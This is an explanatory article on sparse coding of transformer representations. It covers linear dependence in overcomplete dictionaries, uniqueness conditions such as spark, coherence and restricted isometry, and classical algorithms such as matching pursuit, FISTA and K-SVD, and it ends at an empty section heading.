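# Sparse coding of transformer representations and the problem of linearly dependent embeddings

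## What it means to write a transformer's vectors as sparse sums

Sparse coding is a method for writing a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers, as a sum of a few vectors from a large set. Researchers apply it to transformers, the neural networks behind large language models. While a transformer processes a text, it stores the results in vectors of several thousand numbers, and the individual numbers rarely mean anything. Researchers hope that the few vectors in the sum will be meaningful, so that one might stand for the text being about tennis and another for its being a question. But the set contains more vectors than there are numbers in each vector, so its members are linearly dependent, and many different sums produce the same result. Much of the theory concerns the conditions under which only one of these sums has few terms. Whether that sum has anything to do with how the model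 works is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

### The vectors inside a transformer

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary, and the model stores one learned vector, the token embedding, for each token. The count of numbers in each vector is its dimension, d. According to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026), Llama 3 70B has about 128,000 tokens and d = 8,192, and Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 tokens and d = 5,376.

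A token embedding does not depend on context. "Bank" starts out as the same vector in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans, and the network's layers have to distinguish the two meanings. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms of a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back in. After twenty layers, the residual stream at a position is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of those layers at that position. Some of what the layers add comes from other positions, since attention layers copy information between tokens.

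An activation is the vector a model computes at one token position and one place in the network, such as the residual stream after layer 20 or the output of an attention layer. Some papers call it a contextual embedding.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If you rotated it and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of an activation, such as the 17th, to mean anything in particular, and researchers have to find meaningful directions some other way.

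### Bases, dictionaries and codes

A weighted sum of vectors is the result of multiplying each vector by a number and adding the products. A set of vectors is linearly dependent when at least one of them is a weighted sum of the others, and independent otherwise. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are independent, but including (0.6, 0.8) in the set makes it dependent, because (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. In d dimensions, at most d vectors can be independent. A set of exactly d independent vectors is a basis, and every vector can be written as a weighted sum of the basis vectors in exactly one way.

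A dictionary gives up that guarantee. It is a set of m vectors, called atoms, which form the columns of a matrix D. When m is larger than d the dictionary is overcomplete, and its atoms are necessarily linearly dependent. The model behind sparse coding is

x = Dz + e

or, written out, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + e. Here x is the activation, with d numbers. The sparse code z has m numbers, nearly all of them zero, and says how much of each atom goes into the sum. The error e is whatever the sum misses. The letter k stands for the number of atoms with a nonzero weight. Plausible sizes would be d = 4,096, m = 131,072 and k = 50. In a textbook exercise somebody supplies D and only z is unknown. For a language model nobody knows the atoms either, and the dictionary has to come out of the data along with the codes.

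Two common measures of sparsity are L0 and L1. L0 is the number of nonzero weights, k, and L1 is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The code (3, 0, −4) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 7. L0 is the measure people want to minimize, but doing so means searching through far too many combinations of atoms. Standard optimization methods can minimize L1, so it serves as a substitute. However, doubling an atom's length halves its weight, which lowers L1 without making the code any sparser. For this reason, atoms usually have a fixed length of one.

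### One vector, infinitely many codes

The three vectors from above, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), form a dictionary in two dimensions. The vector x = (3, 4) can be written as 3a + 4b or as 5c. More generally, it equals (3 − 0.6t)a + (4 − 0.8t)b + tc for any number t.

| t | Weights on a, b, c | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 6, 8, −5 | 3 | 19 |
| 0 | 3, 4, 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 3 | 6 |
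| 5 | 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 5 |

The same thing happens whenever the number of atoms m exceeds the dimension d. The system x = Dz then has more unknowns than equations, so some nonzero list of weights n satisfies Dn = 0. If z is a solution, so is z plus any multiple of n. In the example, n is (−0.6, −0.8, 1). With 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, there are at least 126,976 linearly independent choices of n, so the exact solutions, if any exist, form a space of at least that many dimensions.

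The default method in linear algebra is to choose the solution whose squared weights have the smallest sum. In the example, that is the row with t = 2.5, which uses all three atoms. This method spreads weight across atoms, so it is poorly suited to finding a short description. Minimizing either L0 or L1 gives 5c instead.

The sparsest code, 5c, isn't necessarily correct. If some process produced x by adding 3a and 4b, 5c would be wrong even though it has fewer terms. Algebra alone can't show how x was produced, so the case for sparsity has to rest on a claim about how transformers build their activations.

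### The linear representation hypothesis

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions without committing to any, but gave many examples, including curve detectors in vision networks and a singular-plural direction among word vectors. They call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and features active together are represented by the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. This is x = Dz again, with the true feature directions as the columns of D. The features themselves can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, since only the last step, from feature values to activation, has to be linear.

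An image network gives a simple example of this. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added the network's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its vector for a picture showing both. The same was true of photographs of a dog and a cat. Over ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's vectors and absent in the raw pixels. Ten examples is not many, but the pixel comparison suggests that the additivity comes from the network rather than from the images.

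*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which all or the vast majority are. The weak version is enough for finding one direction and steering with it. Sparse coding of whole activations relies on something closer to the strong version, because anything in the activation that isn't a direction must end up in the reconstruction error or be spread across unrelated atoms.

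Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, also distinguish between features that enter the activation linearly and those that a linear readout can recover as well, and prove that the second condition is stronger. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. After work by Engels and colleagues on features that need more than one dimension, researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread revisited the 2022 definition and conceded that some of their own writing had been unclear.

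### Superposition, and why m exceeds d

The linear representation hypothesis does not by itself require more features than dimensions. A model with a hundred features in a hundred perpendicular directions would satisfy it. But a language model seems to need more features than it has dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes that if every feature took up its own dimension, the number of features m could not exceed the number of dimensions d. For Llama 3 70B, the limit would be 8,192 features, which looks far too few to cover every person, place, language, grammatical construction and branch of mathematics that the model can write about. If the hypothesis holds and the model does need more features than dimensions, then m is greater than d and the feature directions are linearly dependent.

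The superposition hypothesis describes how a model could represent more features than it has dimensions, by storing them along directions that are almost at right angles. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, measures the angle by cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors pointing the same way. At most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in d dimensions, but far more fit if small cosines are allowed. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active at a time, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store them all and read each one back linearly, to within a small error. For fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with d.

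Luisto finds an average cosine of 0.27 between the token embeddings of GPT-2 and 0.44 between those of one version of BERT, another early transformer. Token embeddings are therefore too closely aligned to be the almost-perpendicular directions. He suggests that each one is a mixture of those directions, which would make two embeddings overlap whenever they share a direction.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues used toy models to test whether training makes use of the available room, which a theorem alone doesn't show. They trained a tiny network to compress five invented features into two numbers and then restore all five, with a final step, the ReLU, that turns negative outputs into zero. When the features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it kept all five. If the features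 were also equally important, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

In the pentagon arrangement, neighbouring directions have a cosine of about 0.31, so one active feature causes a small false reading on each of its two neighbours. The network can cancel these readings with a small negative offset. The other two directions have a cosine of about −0.81 with the active feature's direction, so their false readings are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. When two features are active at once, the false readings can add up, so the arrangement helps only when features are sparse. The experiment shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but the researchers said it was "very unclear what to generalize" to real networks.

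### Why the sparsest code might be the right one

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". It involves tennis, two named players, a championship match, an event in England and a lopsided result. The list could be extended, but it would still be short compared with a list of everything a text might be about. If activations are sums of feature directions, and each text has only a few features, then the true code is sparse, and it makes sense to look for it among sparse codes.

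The weighted sums of any 50 atoms fill a flat, 50-dimensional slice of the space. A finite dictionary has a finite number of these slices, and in 4,096 dimensions they take up no volume, just as a handful of lines takes up no area on a sheet of paper. A vector chosen at random will therefore practically never have an exact code with 50 atoms. If an activation has one, it is more likely that the network built the activation from a few parts than that the code exists by chance. This argument weakens as the permitted error grows, because a big enough dictionary comes fairly close to every vector. It also doesn't rule out two short codes for the same vector. Whether that can happen depends on k and on how the atoms lie relative to one another.

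Sparse coding is older than transformers. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties* (1996), Olshausen and Field learned a dictionary for small patches of nature photographs by penalizing both error and lack of sparsity. Most of the atoms were localized, oriented patterns like those that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), covered the case where the atoms are linearly dependent and argued that sparsity would select only the atoms needed to represent a given image.

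### Three things that go by the name of linear dependence

People who say that a transformer's embeddings are linearly dependent may mean any of three things, and the consequences differ.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a dimension of 8,192 for the 70B model. Because the model has more token embeddings than dimensions, at least 119,808 of the embeddings are weighted sums of the others. An overcomplete dictionary also has more atoms than dimensions, so some of its atoms are weighted sums of the others. In both cases, the same vector can be written as a sum with different sets of weights, as in the table above.

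A transformer's activations can lie mostly in a smaller subspace, regardless of the dictionary used to represent them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that the outputs of attention layers effectively use about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. An atom that points into the unused part of the space at the start of training may never become active, making it a dead atom.

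A feature's direction can be the sum of other features' directions, as with a, b and c, and this can happen in a space of any size. Suppose a dictionary has atoms for "pink" and "elephant", and also one for "pink elephant" that points along their sum. The sparsest code for a vector in that direction will contain "pink elephant" and omit "pink" and "elephant", even if later layers of the model use the two separate features.

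The first and third both concern atoms that are sums of other atoms, but they differ in how many atoms the sum takes. Among random directions in 8,192 dimensions, the smallest linearly dependent set has 8,193 members, far more than a code with 50 atoms would combine. The atoms for "pink", "elephant" and "pink elephant" form a dependent set of only three.

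## When a sparse code is unique although the dictionary is linearly dependent

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. In the "pink elephant" example, the spark is 3. David Donoho and Michael Elad introduced the term in 2003. If the spark is high enough, a sparse code can be unique even though the atoms are linearly dependent.

### Three atoms in a plane

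Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) as before, but let c = (1, 1)/√2, the unit vector halfway between them. No two of these atoms lie on the same line, so every pair is independent. All three together are dependent because a + b = √2c, so the spark is 3.

Codes with one active atom are unique in this dictionary. A multiple of a is never a multiple of b or c, so if you know that a vector came from a single atom, you can identify the atom and its weight.

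With two active atoms, this no longer works. The vector (1, 1) has a two-atom code, a + b, and a one-atom code, √2c. Their L1 costs are 2 and √2, or about 1.41, so both L0 and L1 favour c. For the vector (3, 1), L0 doesn't even produce a winner:

| Code for (3, 1) | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3a + b | 2 | 4 |
| 2a + √2c | 2 | 3.41 |
| −2b + 3√2c | 2 | 6.24 |

Minimizing the L1 norm gives 2a + √2c. It can never give a sum of a and b with positive weights, because replacing equal amounts of a and b with c always lowers the norm. *Polar Polytopes and Recovery of Sparse Representations* describes the same failure for a positive mixture of two atoms with a third between them. If a network built its activations by adding positive multiples of a and b, minimizing L1 would always give the wrong code.

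### The spark condition

If the spark is greater than 2k, no vector has two different codes with at most k active atoms each. Suppose two such codes, z and z′, produce the same vector. Then Dz = Dz′, so their difference n = z − z′ satisfies Dn = 0. Only atoms active in z or z′ can have nonzero weights in n, so n involves at most 2k atoms. If n were not zero, those atoms would be linearly dependent and the spark would be at most 2k. So n is zero, and the codes are the same.

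For every code of at most k atoms to be unique, it is also necessary that every set of 2k or fewer atoms be linearly independent. If some such set is linearly dependent, a weighted sum of its atoms equals zero, with weights that are not all zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different codes for the same vector, each with at most k atoms.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images*, present the result as a test. If a code has fewer than spark/2 active atoms, it is the sparsest one, and there is no need to search through the alternatives. They call this "very elementary and yet quite surprising", since for most problems of this kind you can only check that no small change improves a solution.

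The spark can't exceed d + 1, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent. Unique codes with k atoms therefore need at least 2k dimensions. If the atoms' entries are independent random numbers from, say, a normal distribution, the spark is d + 1 with probability 1. In 768 dimensions, codes with up to 384 atoms would then be unique, whether the dictionary had a thousand atoms or a million.

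The common condition that no two atoms are parallel guarantees unique sparse codes only for k = 1. It means that the spark is at least 3, but k = 2 requires a spark of at least 5, so every set of four atoms must be independent. For example, no two of the atoms "pink", "elephant" and "pink elephant" are parallel, but one vector can still be coded as either "pink elephant" alone or "pink" plus "elephant".

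For k = 50, every set of 100 atoms has to be independent, and a dictionary of 131,072 atoms has more than 10³⁵³ such sets. Cleverer methods than checking every set don't help much in general, because computing the spark is NP-hard (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025). In practice, researchers use conditions that are easier to check, or to prove for random dictionaries.

### What non-negative weights change

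Many dictionaries for language models come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to turn activations into sparse codes and back. The weights in these codes are usually zero or positive, which rules out some competing codes, such as −2b + 3√2c in the table above.

In the proof of the spark condition, if z and z′ are both non-negative, the positive entries of n = z − z′ come from z and the negative ones from z′, so there are at most k of each. Uniqueness can therefore fail only if a dependent set splits in this way. For example, suppose the dictionary contains the three axes in three dimensions and a fourth atom, (1, 1, 1)/√3. The first three atoms sum to √3 times the fourth, so the spark is 4 and two-atom codes are not unique if weights can be negative. They are unique with non-negative weights, because the equation has three atoms on one side. Non-negative weights do not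 remove the ambiguity at k = 2 in the dictionary with "pink" and "elephant", because that equation has two atoms on one side and one on the other.

Sometimes a vector has only one non-negative code, however many atoms a code may use. In the three-atom dictionary, every code for (2, 0) has the form 2a + t(a + b − √2c). The weight on b is negative if t is below zero, and the weight on c is negative if t is above zero, so t must be zero and the only non-negative code is 2a. Finding it requires no minimization, since any non-negative solution is the right one. *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements* (2016) connects early work on the question to radio astronomy, where researchers reconstructed images that were almost entirely black.

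*A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves that the space must have at least 2k + 1 dimensions if every non-negative code with k active atoms is to be the only non-negative code for its vector. Uniqueness also requires that no non-negative combination of atoms cancels to zero, since adding such a combination to any code would give another code for the same vector. All the atoms must therefore lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions practically never do, so picking out a single code with such a dictionary still requires a preference for sparse codes.

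According to *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013), L1 finds every non-negative code with k atoms exactly when the convex shape whose corners are the origin and the atoms is "outwardly k-neighborly". This means that every set of k atoms spans a face of the shape. For a, b and c, the shape is a quadrilateral. The lines from a to c and from c to b are edges, so L1 recovers mixtures of those pairs. The line from a to b runs through the interior, so L1 misses mixtures of a and b.

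### Coherence and the Welch bound

The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. Unlike the spark, it is easy to compute, since 4,096 atoms form only about 8.4 million pairs. It also gives a lower bound on the spark.

Take any p atoms of length one that are linearly dependent, and solve for the one with the largest weight. It is then a sum of the other p − 1 atoms, with weights no larger than 1 in absolute value. Its cosine with itself is 1, and each of the other atoms contributes at most μ to that, so (p − 1)μ is at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and codes with k active atoms are unique if

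k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Bruckstein and colleagues also prove that under this condition, both minimizing the L1 norm and a greedy algorithm that picks one atom at a time find the code. In the three-atom dictionary, μ is 0.707, so the condition is k < 1.21, which correctly allows one active atom.

The Welch bound limits how low the coherence of m atoms in d dimensions can be:

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

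For d = 768 and m = 4,096, the right-hand side is √(3,328/3,144,960), or about 0.0325, so the uniqueness condition becomes k < 15.9. Even a perfect arrangement of atoms would guarantee uniqueness only up to k = 15, and researchers run SAEs of this size at k = 40.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, apply the same theory to transformers. They learned dictionaries for two language models, Pythia-160M with 768 dimensions and Gemma-2-2B with 2,304, using 20, 40 or 80 active atoms. The limits for their dictionary sizes follow from the formulas above:

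| d | m | Lowest possible μ | Last k with a coherence guarantee | Last k at the highest possible spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 4,096 | 0.0325 | 15 | 384 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.0352 | 14 | 384 |
| 2,304 | 4,096 | 0.0138 | 36 | 1,152 |
| 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.0193 | 26 | 1,152 |

The coherence guarantee could cover only the runs on Gemma-2-2B with 20 active atoms, and only if the dictionary's coherence μ were close to the minimum possible. But Valentin and colleagues found pairs of almost parallel atoms in the dictionaries they learned for that model, so μ is close to 1 and the guarantee holds only for k = 1.

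Codes with 40 atoms can still be unique, because the coherence condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. With 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest pair typically has a cosine of about 0.19, so the coherence condition guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 3. The spark of the same dictionary is 769, so its codes are unique up to k = 384.

The guarantee from coherence grows only with the square root of d, while the limit from the spark grows with d. Coherence also depends entirely on the worst pair, so two nearly parallel atoms ruin the guarantee for the whole dictionary, including codes that use neither of them. Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" for this reason. Tropp's *Greed is Good* uses a finer measure, cumulative coherence, which adds up the cosines between one atom and a group of others.

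### Approximate codes and the restricted isometry property

Real activations rarely have an exact sparse code, and the spark is a poor guide to whether an approximate one is unique. Tilting c slightly out of the plane of a and b, to (0.7071, 0.7071, 0.01), makes the three atoms linearly independent. But a + b and √2c still differ by only about 0.014, or 1% of their length. If you accept a reconstruction error larger than that, you can't tell the two codes apart.

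Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, note that the search for sparse codes is generally unstable under noise, but prove that it is stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure, such as low coherence.

The restricted isometry property, which Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced in 2005, measures how close a dictionary comes to this kind of failure. A dictionary has the property for 2k atoms if there is a number δ below 1 such that

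(1 − δ)‖n‖² ≤ ‖Dn‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖n‖²

for every list of weights n with at most 2k nonzero entries. The double bars stand for length. A spark above 2k ensures only that Dn isn't zero when n isn't. The restricted isometry property puts a lower limit on its length.

Suppose two codes with at most k atoms each both reproduce an activation to within an error ε. Their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). For δ = 0.5, this bound is about 2.8ε. For the tilted atom, δ is so close to 1 that the bound is about 283ε, which is too large to be useful. If δ is small enough, L1 minimization also recovers the code approximately.

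Random dictionaries have this property with high probability once d is larger than some constant times k log(m/k). For m = 4,096 and k = 40, k log(m/k) is about 185, so 768 dimensions are enough if the constant is below about four. By this measure, k = 40 looks much more feasible than the coherence bound suggests. But a learned dictionary is not random, and computing δ for a particular dictionary is NP-hard too. Valentin and colleagues suggest the property as a more nuanced measure than coherence and leave its use on transformers to future research.

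### Recovering the dictionary as well as the codes

Everything so far assumes that the dictionary is known, but for a language model it isn't, and a completely different dictionary might explain the data just as well. Some ambiguity always remains, because we can reorder or rescale the atoms and adjust the weights to match without changing any reconstruction. If all atoms have length one, this ambiguity is limited to their order and signs, and requiring non-negative weights fixes the signs.

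Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the data determine the true dictionary, up to the order and scaling of its atoms, if its spark is above 2k and the data contain enough suitable samples. An earlier theorem also required any competing dictionary to satisfy the spark condition and made several assumptions about its codes. Hillar and Sommer drop these requirements, so any method that reproduces every sample exactly with k-sparse codes, using the same number of atoms as the true dictionary, has found that dictionary up to order and scaling.

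For k = 1, each sample lies on the line through one atom, so m samples, one for each atom, determine all the lines. For larger k, the samples that use a given set of k atoms lie in the k-dimensional subspace those atoms span. If another dictionary also gives these samples k-sparse codes, then with enough samples, at least k linearly independent ones must use the same k atoms of that dictionary, so those atoms span the same subspace. Once all the subspaces match, their intersections determine the line through each atom. For example, the plane through atoms 1 and 2 and the plane through atoms 1 and 3 meet only in the line through atom 1.

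This argument needs samples from every set of k atoms, and a dictionary of m atoms has C(m, k) such sets. Hillar and Sommer show that k·C(m, k)² samples are enough, using one collection of codes that works for every dictionary with a high enough spark. For a fixed dictionary, (k + 1)·C(m, k) random samples are enough, with k + 1 drawn from each set. With five atoms and k = 2, the two formulas give 200 and 30 samples. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, the second formula gives about 10⁹⁸, while Valentin and colleagues used 2.6 million activations.

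The formulas give sample counts that are sufficient, but far fewer samples may be enough. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) removes the combinatorial term for dictionaries that are not overcomplete. With r atoms, on the order of r³/(r − k)² samples are enough if they are well spread over the subspaces spanned by r − 1 atoms. For r = 768 and k = 40, that expression is about 855. The result covers only linearly independent atoms, so it doesn't apply to linearly dependent dictionaries.

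Noise further increases the number of samples needed. Valentin and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jung and colleagues for data with normally distributed weights and errors. The bound is proportional to m², where m is the number of atoms, and inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio. Doubling the number of atoms therefore requires four times as much data.

Some experiments also suggest that recovery works with far less data than the theorems require. Hillar and Sommer describe earlier experiments in which researchers used a random matrix to compress 16-by-16 patches of nature photographs to half their size, then learned a dictionary for the compressed patches. The atoms looked like noise, but the codes matched those for the uncompressed patches, and correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the familiar localized, oriented patterns. Dictionary learning also succeeded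 in tests with some measurement error.

Another problem is that features in text do not occur in every combination. If two features were always active together in the same proportion, no amount of data could separate them, and one atom along their sum would give sparser codes than two separate atoms. The theorem's random samples exclude this case.

SAEs don't have the guarantee either. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that a dictionary with a spark above 2k is identifiable up to order and scale when the full distribution of activations is known and no set of k atoms is ruled out. They point out that the usual SAE doesn't require its dictionary to meet the spark condition, so the proof doesn't cover it. Researchers can still check whether a dictionary meets the condition after training.

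*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* reports that if a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest weights, had exactly sparse codes and zero reconstruction error, its encoder and decoder would satisfy a round-trip condition that implies a spark above 2k. The implication makes sense if the encoder recovers z from Dz for every k-sparse code z, since it can't return two different codes for one vector. Perfect reconstruction of a training set would not show that the encoder does this for combinations of atoms missing from the set, and SAEs trained on language models do not reach zero error anyway.

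### Codes that a linear readout can recover

Even when a code is unique, the next layer of the network may be unable to recover it. Minimizing L1 takes many steps, whereas a transformer layer begins by multiplying the activation by a matrix. Garg and colleagues compare how many dimensions L1 minimization and a linear readout each need.

Classical results show that L1 minimization can recover every k-sparse code exactly from on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear readout needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions to recover every feature to within a small error. They also show that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, which nearly matches this lower bound. Ignoring constants, the linear requirement is larger than the classical one by a factor of k/log k, or about 11 for k = 40. Doubling the number of active features roughly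 doubles the classical requirement and roughly quadruples the linear one.

The k² in the required dimension comes from interference. If you measure a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, each other active feature adds an error of up to the coherence μ, so k features can add up to kμ. To keep the total below ε, μ must be below ε/k. Random directions reach that coherence once d is on the order of (log m)/μ², or k² log m/ε². The coherence guarantee for unique codes has the same weakness, because it also lets k grow only with the square root of d.

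But a feature can be measured along a direction other than its own. Garg and colleagues distinguish the representation vector, which the model adds to the activation when a feature is present, from the probe vector, which reads the feature out. Let "cat" have the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" have (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6, so they are far from perpendicular. Yet the probe (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Each probe needs to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features, but the representation vectors can be close to one another.

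They even construct cases in which all the representation vectors are almost parallel and a linear readout still works. A dictionary with high coherence can therefore still have readable features. This depends on long vectors. If all representation and probe vectors have lengths near one, the two vectors for each feature must nearly coincide, and the vectors for different features must be nearly perpendicular.

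The lower bound holds even if the probes are chosen freely. The responses of all m probes to all m representation vectors form a table of rank at most d, whose diagonal entries have to be close to 1 and whose other entries have to be small. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with such small off-diagonal entries must have high rank, so if d is too low, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes. It follows by a counting argument that at least 2k features interfere with some single feature. At least k of them push its reading in the same direction, and their combined effect exceeds the permitted error.

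Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't improve the scaling for features that are either present or absent, with k below √m. The result applies to the model's own layers and to the many SAE encoders that consist of one linear step, a bias and a ReLU.

All these bounds are for the worst case, so they have to hold for every combination of k features, including combinations that never occur together in any text. In a perfectly arranged dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, 39 other active features of strength 1 could add a false reading of up to 1.27, which is more than the true reading of 1. If the signs of their contributions were random, the false reading would typically be about 0.2.

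## Classical sparse coding of word, token and contextual embeddings

A sparse code can be unique and still be hard to find. Finding the best code with k atoms is NP-hard, so in practice people use approximate methods. The main ones come from signal processing and predate transformers. Researchers applied them first to word vectors and later to token embeddings and activations.

### Matching pursuit

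Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published in 1993, builds a code one atom at a time. It keeps track of the residual r, the part of the vector x that the code doesn't yet account for. If all atoms have length one, the steps are:

1. Start with all weights at zero and r = x.
2. Compute the dot product of r with every atom, and pick the atom for which it is largest in absolute value.
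3. Add that dot product to the atom's weight, and subtract the same multiple of the atom from r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k atoms are active.

For x = (3, 4) and the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the dot products are 3, 4 and 5, so the method picks the third atom with a weight of 5. The residual is then zero, so the code is complete.

Orthogonal matching pursuit changes step 3. After each pick, it recomputes the weights of all the atoms picked so far, so that their weighted sum is as close to x as possible. The residual is then perpendicular to all of these atoms, so the method never picks the same one twice. Plain matching pursuit may have to pick the same atom many times to correct its weight.

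Both methods are greedy and can pick the wrong atom when two atoms are nearly parallel. Suppose a dictionary contains "red" = (1, 0, 0), "car" = (0, 1, 0) and "scarlet" = (0.99, 0.1, 0.1). The cosine between "red" and "scarlet" is 0.99. A network adds "red" and 0.2 times "car", which gives x = (1, 0.2, 0). The three atoms are linearly independent, so this is the only exact code. However, "scarlet" also overlaps slightly with "car", which raises its dot product with x to 1.01. The dot product of "red" with x is 1, so both methods pick "scarlet" first.

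The second pick is "car", with a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.2, because "scarlet" already covers part of that direction. If the limit is two atoms, both methods stop there, with one wrong atom and an error of about 10%. If a third atom were allowed, orthogonal matching pursuit would add "red", recompute the weights and recover the true code, with "scarlet" at zero. Plain matching pursuit would move the weight from "scarlet" to "red" only about 1% at a time.

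### Minimizing L1 with FISTA

Methods based on L1 adjust all the weights together instead of picking atoms one by one. They look for the code z that minimizes

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 norm. A larger λ gives sparser codes and larger errors. FISTA, which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009, finds the minimum by repeating three operations:

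1. Change each weight in proportion to the dot product of its atom with the current residual. This reduces the error.
2. Move each weight toward zero by a fixed amount proportional to λ, and set it to zero if it would change sign. This is where the sparsity comes from.
3. Before the next round, go a little further in the direction in which the weights have just moved. This momentum makes the method much faster.

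For non-negative codes, the second operation also sets every negative weight to zero.

Unlike a greedy method, FISTA can undo an early mistake, and it converges to the lowest value of the formula. But the code with the lowest value may not be the true one, because the penalty makes weights too small. If x is 3 times a single atom and λ is 0.5, the weight that minimizes the formula is 2.5. In the example with "red" and "scarlet", this shrinkage also adds the wrong atom, "scarlet". If only "red" and "car" were active, shrinkage would leave a residual of (λ, λ, 0). The dot product of "scarlet" with that residual is 1.09λ, which is more than the penalty of λ per unit of weight, so giving "scarlet" a small weight lowers the total. This happens for every positive λ, although a smaller λ gives "scarlet" less weight.

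| Method | "red" | "scarlet" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True code | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Matching pursuit, two atoms | 0 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, two atoms | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

### Learning the atoms with K-SVD

When the dictionary is unknown too, the usual approach is to alternate. You fix the atoms and compute the codes, then fix which atoms each code uses and improve the atoms, and repeat. K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006, uses a pursuit method for the coding step and updates the atoms one at a time:

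1. Collect the samples whose codes use the atom.
2. From each of these samples, subtract the contributions of all the other atoms.
3. Find the line through the origin that best fits what is left, and point the atom along it. This direction is the first singular vector of the matrix of leftovers, hence the "SVD" in the name.
4. Reset the atom's weight in each sample to match the new direction.

Suppose the atom is (1, 0) and the leftovers of two samples are (2, 1) and (4, 2). Both point in the direction (0.89, 0.45), which becomes the new atom. Its weights become 2.24 and 4.47, and the error for these samples disappears. Samples that don't use the atom are unaffected, and no code gains an extra atom.

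A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes K-SVD as a generalization of k-means clustering, which also alternates between assigning samples to clusters and moving the clusters. K-SVD lets each sample belong to several clusters instead of just one. Like k-means, it can get stuck in a suboptimal solution. Valentin and colleagues note that convergence guarantees exist for such methods but rest on assumptions that typically fail in practice. The four steps also don't prevent two atoms from becoming almost parallel.

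### Sparse codes for word vectors

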